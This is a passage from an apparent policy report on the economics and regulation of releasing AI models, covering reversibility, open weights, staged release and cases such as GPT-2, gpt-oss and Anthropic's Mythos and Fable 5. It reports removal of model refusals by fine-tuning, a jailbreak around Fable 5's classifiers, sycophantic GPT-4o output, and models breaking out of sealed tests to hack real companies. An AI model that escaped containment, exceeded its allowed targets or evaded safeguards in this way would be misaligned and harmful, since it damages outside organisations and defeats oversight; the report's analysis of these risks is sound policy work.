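Developers can use contracts to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), another British parliamentary report, argues that powerful developers are too free to do this. Those businesses are often less able to spot a risk or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm.

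Liability works best for harms that are common, traceable and smaller than the developer's assets. In the earlier example, holding back a safe model causes a loss of 1 and releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of 50. A developer that had to pay the full 50 would hold the model back once the probability of danger passed 2%. If it had only 10 in assets, its cut-off would rise to about 9%, and it would release a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous.

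## Keeping a release reversible

The calculations so far have treated release as a single decision, but a developer can often release a model, observe its effects and withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. Being able to withdraw it has a value of its own, whatever the size of the harm. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) makes the same point about wild land. A government that builds on the land cannot restore the wilderness, but one that waits may learn how much the land is worth undeveloped, and it can still build later.

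Graham-Tomasi (1985) argues in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* that someone who expects to learn more should therefore demand a larger benefit before building than someone who doesn't. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "quasi-option value", often shortened to option value.

### A release over two periods

Suppose a model brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. It has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it also causes harm of 80 in each period of use. The expected harm is 8 per period, so a period of use is worth 10 − 8 = 2 on average. The table compares the developer's choices for harms of 80 and 150.

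| Choice | Value if the harm is 80 | Value if the harm is 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Release with no way back | 2 × (10 − 8) = 4 | 2 × (10 − 15) = −10 |
| Wait one period and learn the truth | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Release, learn the truth, withdraw if dangerous | 2 + 9 = 11 | −5 + 9 = 4 |
| Wait one period, learn nothing, then release | 2 | −5 |

With a harm of 80, a release that the developer can withdraw is worth 7 more than one it cannot, even though the probability and size of the harm are the same. This difference is the option value, which is the 10% chance that the model is dangerous multiplied by the net loss of 70 (harm of 80 less benefit of 10) that the developer avoids by withdrawing the model for the second period. Graham-Tomasi describes such an amount as a "shadow tax". A developer considering an irreversible release should subtract 7 from the value of releasing now, and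 since the first period is worth only 2, it should wait.

Early release is the better choice here if the developer can reverse it, even though people often equate precaution with delay. It is worth 11, compared with 9 for waiting, because users benefit while the developer learns. A dangerous model would still cause a net loss of 70 in the first period, so someone following maximin would wait. If the release were irreversible, the loss could be 140.

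Waiting is useful only if someone learns something in the meantime. A pause in which nobody tests the model is worth 2, less than even an irreversible release, because it gives up a period of use. Imperfect tests can still make waiting better than an irreversible release. If they would expose a dangerous model with probability *q*, waiting is worth 2 + 7*q*, which is the higher value once *q* passes 2/7, or about 29%.

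If the harm is 150, waiting is better than even a reversible release, with an expected value of 9 compared with 4. The first period of use has an expected value of −5, and the developer could get the information it provides by waiting. The two choices have equal value when the harm is 100.

Reversibility also helps little when the harm arrives all at once. Suppose a dangerous model did all its damage in the first period, 160 instead of 80 in each of two periods. Release would then be worth 4 whether or not the developer could withdraw the model, because there would be no further harm to prevent, while waiting would be worth 9. For example, withdrawing a model that has helped someone start a pandemic doesn't end the pandemic, whereas withdrawing a chatbot that gives bad medical advice protects its future users.

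### Learning in the laboratory and learning from use

The table assumes that waiting and release reveal the truth equally well. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology whose risks society learns about over time, and find that gradual adoption is best. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that in their model this learning happens however few people use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and instead assumes that harms come to light only through use, and that wider use makes their discovery more likely. This assumption generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it.

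Gans assumes that only use can reveal the danger, which changes the right choice when the harm is 150. Waiting then provides no information, and never releasing the model is worth 0. Reversible release is still worth 4, and its value stays above 0 until the harm reaches 190. So for harms between 100 and 190, the right choice depends on whether laboratory tests can find the danger.

The same assumption can support a partial release when nobody can take the model back from people who already have it. Suppose a dangerous model is half as likely to be detected if half as many people use it. With a harm of 80, starting with half the users is worth 4.75, compared with 4 for releasing to everyone at once. This is the basic economic argument for releasing in stages.

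Each assumption fits some of the harms of generative AI. Researchers can watch novices in a laboratory before release, as Hong and colleagues did. Predicting how millions of people will behave after months of confiding in a chatbot would be much harder. Gans is mainly concerned with familiar harms, such as misinformation and job losses. For a harm that could kill thousands, learning from use may mean waiting for the first disaster, so even a mediocre laboratory test is better.

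### From a hosted chatbot to a public download

Real releases differ in how much control the developer keeps.

| Form of release | What the developer can still do | What limits a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Watch for misuse, tighten filters, close accounts, switch the model off | Harm already done; theft of the weights |
| Update to a hosted model | Bring back the previous version | Someone has to notice the problem |
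| Model built into other firms' products | Replace the model or cut it off | Those products may fail or behave differently |
| Open weights | Publish a safer version and urge people to adopt it | Existing copies keep working |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published that August, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

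The release of a hosted model is reversible only while the model's weights stay secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

Users can also make a hosted model hard to withdraw. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston, described the general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses rely on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

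The two-period example shows how users' dependence on a model reduces option value. Suppose that withdrawing a dangerous model would cause its users a loss of S. With a harm of 80, reversible release is worth 11 − 0.1 × S. If S is 20, it is worth no more than waiting. If S is 70, withdrawing the model is as bad as leaving it in use, so the release is irreversible in practice, even though the developer can still withdraw it.

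Some of this dependence is emotional. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. A company that uses a model in its accounting or customer-service software is more likely to find switching hard because it has to test the replacement.

Collingridge recommended choosing flexible technologies, developing them in small steps and limiting the harm from mistakes. For generative AI, a hospital might keep a second supplier, or enough trained staff to manage without a model for a week. *The right way to regulate AI* (2024), a commentary in the Oman Observer, similarly recommends institutional and infrastructure reforms that would make AI adoption easier to reverse, as a form of insurance. These measures cost money, but the example gives a sense of their worth, since reducing S from 70 to 20 would add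 5 to the value of release.

### What nobody can undo about open weights

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang (2026) puts the critical boundary at the point where the public can download a model's weights, because the developer's controls don't apply to downloaded copies. Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can delete them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers such removal a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who has kept a copy can still use it or upload it elsewhere. The developer also can't make people install a corrected version, so a flaw may remain for years in products built on the original.

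Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A ban on selling such tools, like the one the EU adopted in 2026, doesn't delete the copies people already have.

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still publish them later, but it cannot take back weights it has already published. The advantage of waiting doesn't last indefinitely, because other developers may publish an equally capable model. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. Holding back a frontier model might therefore give defenders a few months to repair their software, while holding back a model that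 is already behind the frontier would give them less time.

### Safeguards that survive modification

A hosted model runs behind filters on the developer's computers, but anyone running an open-weight model can leave the filters out. The developer can train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can remove these refusals, and even customisation for a harmless purpose sometimes weakens them. Once one team has deliberately removed the refusals, it can publish the altered model for people who lack the skill to do so themselves. However, the largest models need expensive hardware that many would-be attackers cannot afford.

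The most durable safeguard now available is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, because nobody can recover knowledge that a model never had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which filtering was ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added afterwards. Filtering can also remove useful abilities. According to Casper and colleagues, it works better for a broad technical field than for general tendencies such as toxicity. They doubt that it can separate closely connected skills such as attacking and defending computers. A user may also be able to supply the missing information in a document.

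Researchers are also trying to make safeguards "tamper-resistant", so that removing them would take almost as much work as training a new model. So far, other researchers have often defeated these methods with a small amount of extra training. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, and that developers can only hope to make the process burdensome. That may deter many people, but the developer still has no way to withdraw the model if someone succeeds.

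### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

If attackers can alter a model, testing only the version the developer publishes will underestimate the danger. A model that refuses every question about pathogens scores zero on a test of dangerous knowledge, however much it knows. To account for this, OpenAI's researchers acted as attackers before the release of gpt-oss and trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning.

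OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without damaging its other abilities. They then trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises. They compared the results with leading open-weight models from China and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "high" capability threshold.

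In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on a test of practical know-how and below it on OpenAI's other tests. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight competitor. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The version altered for hacking improved very little and did worse than o3. Without hints, neither model completed any of the attacks on simulated networks.

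Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already freely available, and OpenAI released it. They probably overstated the addition, because they didn't put the competing models through the same malicious training. But their training data were limited and they gave the model fairly simple tools, so they may also have understated the danger.

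The tests were far more demanding than a check on whether the published model refuses bad requests. But they measured what OpenAI could get out of gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, and people will be able to run their copies with whatever tools and training methods exist in 2030. A developer that hosts its model can repeat the tests each year and act on the results, while one that releases the weights has to leave enough safety margin at release to cover later improvements in tools and methods. The tests also showed how uncertain safeguards can be, since OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology training data with no visible effect on the model's biology scores.

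### A framework from an open-weight developer

In November 2026 the Chinese AI company Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It recommends lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones. For example, if a hosted model needs stricter safeguards once it solves 50 of 100 hacking exercises, an open one might need them at 35. It leaves the size of the reduction to an overall judgement about the model's abilities, who might misuse it and in what settings, and how well society could cope.

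Developers would judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it and place it in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even from modified copies, and the developer could publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer would restrict access or release the model gradually. In the red zone, the developer would suspend the release. If new evidence moved a published model into the red zone, only others could act, for example by removing it from download sites or improving defences.

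This approach combines risk tiers with a precautionary adjustment for irreversibility. It is less precautionary about loss of control over AI. Tse and colleagues leave that risk off their list because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. That plan would be reasonable for a hosted model, but nobody will be able to recall published weights when the evidence arrives.

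Tse and colleagues offer Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of careful release. In August 2026 the company first let selected security partners examine the model, then widened access, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Anthropic argued the next month that GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Z.AI publishes open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Z.AI can no longer withdraw the weights, even if Anthropic is right.

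### Marginal risk

In the 2025 edition of their report, Bengio and colleagues described a broad consensus that people should judge openness by its marginal risk. Marginal risk is how much a release raises or lowers a risk compared with what existing models and other technologies already make possible. For example, withholding a model protects hardly anyone if three equally capable ones are already free to download.

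The option to withdraw a release has no value if the release's marginal risk is low enough. Suppose that most of the harm of 80 would happen anyway through other open models, and that a dangerous release would add only 8 per period. Its benefit of 10 would still exceed the added harm, so there would be no reason to withdraw it.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, applied the test to its open-weight model Inkling. The company ran its own evaluations, brought in four outside organisations and used fine-tuning to try to elicit the model's most harmful capabilities. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to process images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make existing dangers easier to exploit. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

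Small additions can still accumulate, as in the earlier example of ten models that each raised a novice's chances by 20%. Every developer would pass the test, yet the industry could exceed a level of risk that experts had called intolerable without anyone deciding to do so. Because a release cannot be taken back, it also becomes a permanent part of the baseline for the next one.

OpenAI's researchers warned of this in their gpt-oss study and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. A fixed baseline, like the one in OpenAI's framework, would be simpler to enforce, but it could make a company hold back a model because of dangers that its competitors' released models already pose.

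Developers who judge a release by its marginal risk should also judge it by its marginal benefit. If a release adds little danger because equivalent models are already available, it may add little benefit for the same reason, unless it is cheaper, works in a neglected language or comes with better documentation.

### The case for openness

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, *Media Monitor* reports. Thinking Machines Lab says users can inspect and revise the assumptions that an open model's engineers built into it. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can adapt one to a language that large developers ignore. Researchers with access to the weights can also do kinds of safety research that aren't possible through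 a chat window.

Many of these users value irreversibility. A company that builds on a hosted model depends on a supplier that may raise the price, change the model or close the account, but nobody can take away weights the company has downloaded. The concentration of AI in a few companies may also be hard to reverse. A regulator that counted only the irreversible harms of openness would make the mistake that Sunstein attributes to precaution, looking at some risks and ignoring the rest.

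In computer security, a capable model helps both attackers and defenders, and nobody has established which side gains more from open weights. James Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one way in, and cites early polling of experts that suggests attackers may have the advantage in the short term.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes the precautionary case. It argues that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks, and it warns against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. Thinking Machines Lab would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". Under either rule, a developer without good evidence should keep its weights private, but the rules differ over what the evidence must show. Thinking Machines Lab mainly assessed whether Inkling was worse than existing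 open models. *Beyond the Binary* requires evidence that the risks are under control, and a model no worse than existing ones could fail that test because the risks of the existing models might not be under control either.

The two-period example shows roughly how large the benefits of openness would have to be. If the harm is again 80, and opening the weights raises the benefit per period from 10 to B without changing the danger, immediate open release is worth 2 × (B − 8). This exceeds the 11 from a hosted release once B passes 13.5. But the developer could also host the model for one period and open it only if it proved safe, which is worth 2 + 0.9 × B. Opening at once is better only if B is above about 16.4, so openness would have to make the model nearly two-thirds more valuable. This probably overstates the value of hosting first, because watching people use a filtered model doesn't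 reveal everything an attacker could do with the weights, so the developer would also need tests like OpenAI's.

A single country may not be able to act by itself on such calculations. Hedlin notes that most capable open-weight models are now Chinese. If American developers stopped publishing weights, many users would download GLM or Qwen instead, so he wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

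The AI Act has no stricter test for releases that nobody can reverse. It exempts providers of many free and open-source models from some of the documentation required for other general-purpose models. The exemption doesn't cover models that carry systemic risk, whose providers have the same duties as those that host their models. A precautionary regulator would ask for more evidence before an open release than before a hosted one, even if the two models were identical.

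## Releasing in stages

In the earlier two-period example, a developer that could not take its model back did better by starting with half the users than by releasing to everyone at once. Staged release extends this idea. The developer gives a model to a small group, observes what happens, and widens access only if the results meet conditions it set in advance.

Those conditions distinguish staged release from an ordinary gradual launch. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it phased in access for subscribers. It expected very high demand and had limited computing capacity, so it would have needed the same timetable for a harmless model.

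AI companies follow no common sequence, but a complete one could have five stages:

| Stage | Who has access | What the developer measures | What it must show to go on | What sends the model back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | Staff and hired testers, in a sealed environment | Dangerous abilities, with safeguards off | Each ability is below its threshold or has a safeguard that works | The model gets out of the test environment |
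| Selected outsiders | Vetted organisations, under contract | Performance on real work; attempts to break the safeguards | Outsiders confirm the results and find no general way round the safeguards | A general way round the safeguards; leaked access |
| Limited public access | A capped number of ordinary users | Misuse, complaints, harmless requests wrongly blocked | Misuse stays below a set rate for a set time | A serious incident; rising misuse |
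| General access | Anyone, through the developer's servers | The same, plus rare and slow harms | For open weights: altered copies stay below the thresholds too | New evidence of serious harm |
| Open weights, if at all | Anyone, on their own computers | Whatever users report | – | Nothing can |

As in a drug trial, the developer should put numbers on these conditions before each stage begins. Suppose it will accept at most one successful misuse per million conversations during two months of limited access. If it sees three in the first million, it keeps the model in limited access.

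Staging also reduces how much the developer has to prove at once. A safety case for 50 vetted security teams has to cover far fewer users and motives than one for the public.

### The EU's rule for modified organisms

European law already requires the staged release of genetically modified organisms, such as maize with an added gene for resisting insects. Directive 2001/18/EC, which invokes the precautionary principle in its first article, adopts a "step by step" approach. Developers may loosen containment and enlarge the release only if evaluation of the earlier steps shows that the next one can go ahead.

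Modified maize normally starts in a laboratory or greenhouse. Before a field trial, the company sends the national authority an environmental risk assessment and a monitoring plan. The authority has 90 days to respond, and the company can't plant without the authority's written consent. After the trial, the company reports the results. To sell seed, it must apply again after satisfactory field tests in the kinds of ecosystem the crop might affect. Consent to sell lasts at most ten years, and authorities can stop a release if new evidence of risk appears.

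An AI regulator could copy two parts of this. A public authority judges each step, and the company needs new consent for the next one even if nothing went wrong. The timing is harder to copy. A growing season gives a field trial a natural length, but a developer may replace its model before a 90-day review ends. The rule also has not led to widespread release. By the mid-2020s, EU farmers were growing only one modified crop commercially, although political opposition was a major reason for that.

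### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to stage the release of a language model. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could continue a passage of text in a plausible style. It held back the full version at first because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published the model in four versions over nine months.

| Date | Parameters |
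|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million |
| May 2019 | 355 million |
| August 2019 | 774 million |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI released progressively larger versions of the model, and anyone could download each one. It couldn't take a version back after releasing it, so if something had gone wrong, it could only have withheld the next size.

OpenAI and its partners used the time between releases for research. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, slightly higher than the 774-million-parameter version (6.72) and clearly higher than the 355-million-parameter one (6.07). Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full version's text about 95% of the time, but considered this too unreliable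 for the detector to be used alone. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse.

Many researchers had thought from the start that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and that withholding the model attracted publicity and made independent study harder. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published their own copy of the full-size model. Training it took about $50,000 of cloud computing. They reasoned that if they could copy GPT-2, so could someone with worse intentions. OpenAI released its full version more than two months later.

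The lack of misuse doesn't show whether the delay was worthwhile. People may have used the time to prepare, or GPT-2 may not have been much use to criminals. The second explanation seems more likely, since no wave of abuse followed the full release either. OpenAI had also published no threshold for releasing the next size, so outsiders couldn't tell what finding would have made the company stop.

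### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Seven years later, Anthropic held back a model with much more dangerous abilities. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026), describing it as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

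Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. The recipients were supposed to find and repair flaws before attackers got comparable models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) later estimated that attackers would get them in 6 to 12 months.

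Some critics reacted much as others had to GPT-2. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt". It argued that Anthropic had little to lose by creating a buzz as long as the model outperformed its main competitors. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who objected that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model.

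Britain's AI Security Institute was one of the few outsiders able to test the model. It reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was more capable than earlier ones and significantly better at simulated multi-step attacks. Such testing is an advantage of giving selected outsiders access, provided that some of them have no stake in the result.

Anthropic reported that by 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, but repairs to these projects were much slower.

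| Open-source flaws rated high or critical, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had repaired about 14% of the 530 flaws Anthropic had reported to them, which included some that it passed on unchecked at their request. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The repair count probably misses some repairs, and many of the reports were recent. The security industry normally gives maintainers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. Anthropic launched a public model of the same class 63 days after announcing the project, so even a flaw reported on the first day was still within that period.

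*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence. It distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it, or working out how to use it in an attack. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured exploitation, into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

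The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on looking for them had also risen steeply, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, a heavily checked open-source program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities weren't just hype, and that making them widely available would force everyone to patch software much faster.

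Epoch AI's distinction affects how useful the restricted stage was. Keeping the model from the public prevented attackers from using its unusual skill at exploitation. But the defenders' gains may have come as much from the free credits and publicity as from exclusive access, and a project using models already on sale could have produced some of those gains.

### Who decided that the stage could end

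In April, Anthropic said that a wider release would need safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them first on a less dangerous model. On 22 May, it wrote that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards. On 2 June, it extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations and repeated that it had not yet developed the safeguards it needed. On 9 June, it judged its safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and launched Claude Fable 5.

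Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched that day for Glasswing partners only. On Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. They pass such requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests as well, and estimated that they would intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions.

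Before the launch, Anthropic offered rewards to anyone who could get round the safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Other outside testers found none either, though the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic's technical report on the models says that breaking the cyber safeguards is ["extremely difficult (though not impossible)"](#).

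That is substantial evidence, and some of it came from outsiders. But Anthropic had never published how many hours of failed attacks would be enough, and it judged the evidence sufficient itself, though it stood to earn money from the release. Its change of position within a week may only mean that the last tests had come in, but without a published condition, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had lowered its standard instead.

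On 12 June the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and found that they could do the same. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it objected that applying the standard behind the order across the industry would essentially halt the release of new frontier models.

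On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls, and public access to Fable 5 resumed the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) put the interruption at 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

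Anthropic ended the first restricted stage and the government ended the second, both without a previously published threshold. Anthropic has since proposed one part of such a threshold, a scale for jailbreaks that it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right.

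Anthropic had also skipped a stage. It went from serving about 200 vetted organisations to releasing a model that, by Anthropic's account, reached hundreds of millions of people within days. If it had first spent a few weeks with a capped number of ordinary users, the dispute over jailbreaks might have reached a crisis while far fewer customers depended on the model.

### When the test itself causes harm

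Internal testing, the stage that looks safest because the public has no access, can still harm outsiders, as several organisations found in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a sealed test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' real systems in six of those runs. The earliest cases dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

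Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Google said the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one security challenge 122 times in July, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

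OpenAI's models found their own way out through an unknown flaw, whereas Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors. In Anthropic's tests, the testers thought they had closed the environment's internet connection, but it was still open. The instructions described everything as a simulation but set no clear limits on what the models could attack, and nobody was watching closely enough to stop them. The models also ran without the safeguards of the public versions, because the testers wanted to see their full abilities.

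Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September, after a more detailed assessment, it judged the behaviour itself misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. It has also brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.

These incidents complicate the case for demanding more proof before release. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500. If a law made developers run ten times as many tests under the same conditions, one would expect about 60 such runs. Using outside testers doesn't remove the problem, because a mistake by a tester that serves several developers can affect all of them. One such company, Irregular, was involved in the incidents at Google, Meta and Anthropic.

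The solution is to set safety conditions for the first stage as well. EU law does this for genetically modified micro-organisms, sorting laboratory work into four risk classes and prescribing containment measures for each. For AI, before testing a model's hacking skills with the safeguards off, a developer might have to confirm that the environment is sealed, specify which systems the model may attack, and arrange for someone to monitor the runs live.

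### Learning from use

OpenAI and others defend what they call iterative deployment. They argue that no laboratory can predict everything people will do with a model, so developers should release models early and often, each only a little more capable than the last. They say this lets developers learn from real use and gives society time to adapt.

Fable 5 gives this argument some support. Testers spent thousands of hours on its safeguards before launch, yet a disputed way around them emerged within three days. Only use by real customers could show how often the classifiers would interrupt ordinary work. Similarly, OpenAI had to withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. Flattery that seems minor in one answer can do harm over weeks of conversation.

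But a stage reveals only the harms that its users can cause or suffer. Project Glasswing's partners were vetted defenders, so their experience showed how useful Mythos Preview was for repairing software. It revealed very little about how criminals would attack the safeguards on a public version, so Anthropic needed separate tests for that.

Small stages also miss rare harms. If a model seriously harms one user in a million, a trial with 100,000 users has only about a 10% chance of containing even one case. General release to 100 million users would produce about 100 cases. For a 95% chance of at least one case occurring during a trial, a developer would need around three million users, which is no longer a small release. Someone would also have to recognise the case and connect it with the model.

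Some effects appear only when many people use a model. If one job applicant in a hundred uses AI to write a covering letter, employers notice nothing, but if nearly all applicants do, employers can no longer learn much from the letters, even about applicants who write their own. A trial with 1% of users wouldn't show this, however long it ran. A developer could learn more by giving the model to everyone in one town or profession than by spreading the same number of users across the world.

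Another objection to staged release is that a rival may release an equally capable model first, in which case the careful developer loses customers and the public faces the danger anyway. The copy of GPT-2 appeared six months after OpenAI's announcement. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic expected a lead of 6 to 12 months but launched Fable 5 after about two, so this kind of competition did not obviously force the launch. A lead is useful only if people use it to patch software, as they did in those two months with 271 repairs to Firefox.

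Competition is a stronger reason for common rules than for skipping stages. A company that delays a release on its own loses ground to its competitors, but a legal requirement would delay them too, at least those the law reaches. The requirement could set conditions at each stage or impose the fixed waiting periods that some have proposed.

Staged release suits harms that are fairly common, quick to appear and possible to stop. Tests done before the public gets access give better evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

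A stage can also last indefinitely. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced the Glasswing arrangement with three permanent levels of access for verified security professionals, who can use more of its models' hacking abilities than the public can. This avoids having to prove that the full model is safe for everyone, but it leaves the developer to decide who counts as a legitimate defender.

### What the AI Act requires

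The AI Act does not require staged release. For a general-purpose model, the main legal event is placing it on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, even free of charge. A commercial trial with selected European customers could therefore count. After that, the provider can expand from 50 customers to 50 million without seeking approval, although the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk continue.

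The Code of Practice mentions staging as one possible safeguard. A signatory might start with vetted users, widen access as monitoring results come in, or hold back the weights at first. It can choose other safeguards instead if they make the risk acceptable. The Code sets no minimum length for a stage and no test for when a stage can end.

The Act comes closest to the rule for modified organisms in its provisions on testing high-risk systems in real conditions, such as trying out a hiring tool on actual applicants before it goes on sale. The provider needs a plan approved by the national authority, although in some countries the provider may treat 30 days of silence from the authority as approval. Participants must normally give informed consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more.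 But this testing is optional, and a provider may go straight to market once it has met the ordinary high-risk duties.

The Act doesn't cover most research and testing done before a model reaches the market. This exclusion doesn't extend to deliberate testing in real conditions, but a test that was meant to be sealed and reaches real companies by accident doesn't fit that category well. Laws against computer intrusion may still apply after the damage is done. By contrast, the directive on genetically modified organisms requires a company to get permission before its first field trial.

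## Who can stop or withdraw a model, and on what evidence

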